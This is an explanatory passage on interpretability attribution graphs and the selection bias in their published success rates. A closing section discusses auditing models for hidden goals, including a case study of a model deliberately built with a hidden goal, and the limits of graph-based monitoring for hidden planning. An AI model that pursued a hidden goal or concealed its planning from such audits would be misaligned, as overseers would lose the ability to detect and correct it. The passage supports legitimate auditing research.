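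Selection can also make some mechanisms look more or less common than they are. Suppose that out of 100 prompts, a model handles 40 mainly through its MLPs and 60 mainly by choosing where to attend. If the graphs are readable for 20 of the first kind and 5 of the second, the method succeeds on a quarter of the prompts, but 80% of those successes involve mainly MLP mechanisms, compared with 40% of all the prompts. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their tools' limitations bias their sample, and Ameisen and colleagues chose cases in which attention was not the central step.

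In the rhyme study, which has one of the few rates in the companion paper, Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. Haiku may plan only some of its rhymes, or it may plan nearly all of them while the CLT lacks features for many of the words. The graphs alone can't distinguish these explanations, so the rate doesn't measure how often Haiku plans or how often the CLT captures its plans.

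Studies with datasets fixed in advance give more meaningful rates. Birardi and Paulo tried every possible swap between states, so their results include the failures. Such studies can still filter their examples. Hanna and Ameisen intervened only on couplets that a model had already rhymed correctly, which they note inflated one of their comparison figures to nearly 100%.

### Using graphs to audit a model

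Auditors check whether a model has some worrying property, such as a hidden goal, and a single prompt can be enough to show that it does. Lindsey and colleagues say their methods can sometimes reveal concerning steps in a model's reasoning that its responses don't make clear. In one case study, they examine a model that other researchers built to have a hidden goal. This tests the method under favourable conditions, because the auditors know there is something to find.

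Showing that a model has no such property is much harder. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and that a graph would expose such a goal a quarter of the time. If the graph shows nothing suspicious, the probability falls only to about 16%. More graphs would help if their failures were independent, but they may not be, since every graph will miss the goal if the CLT has no feature for it.

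An ordinary graph also starts from one output token, but a hidden goal may influence many sentences without determining any single revealing word. Hanna and Ameisen suggest starting instead from a direction in the model's activity that represents a broader action, such as refusing or making a certain suggestion. Little work has done this so far. Hanna and Ameisen consider monitoring models for hidden planning a significant technical challenge, partly because few open transcoders exist for large models.
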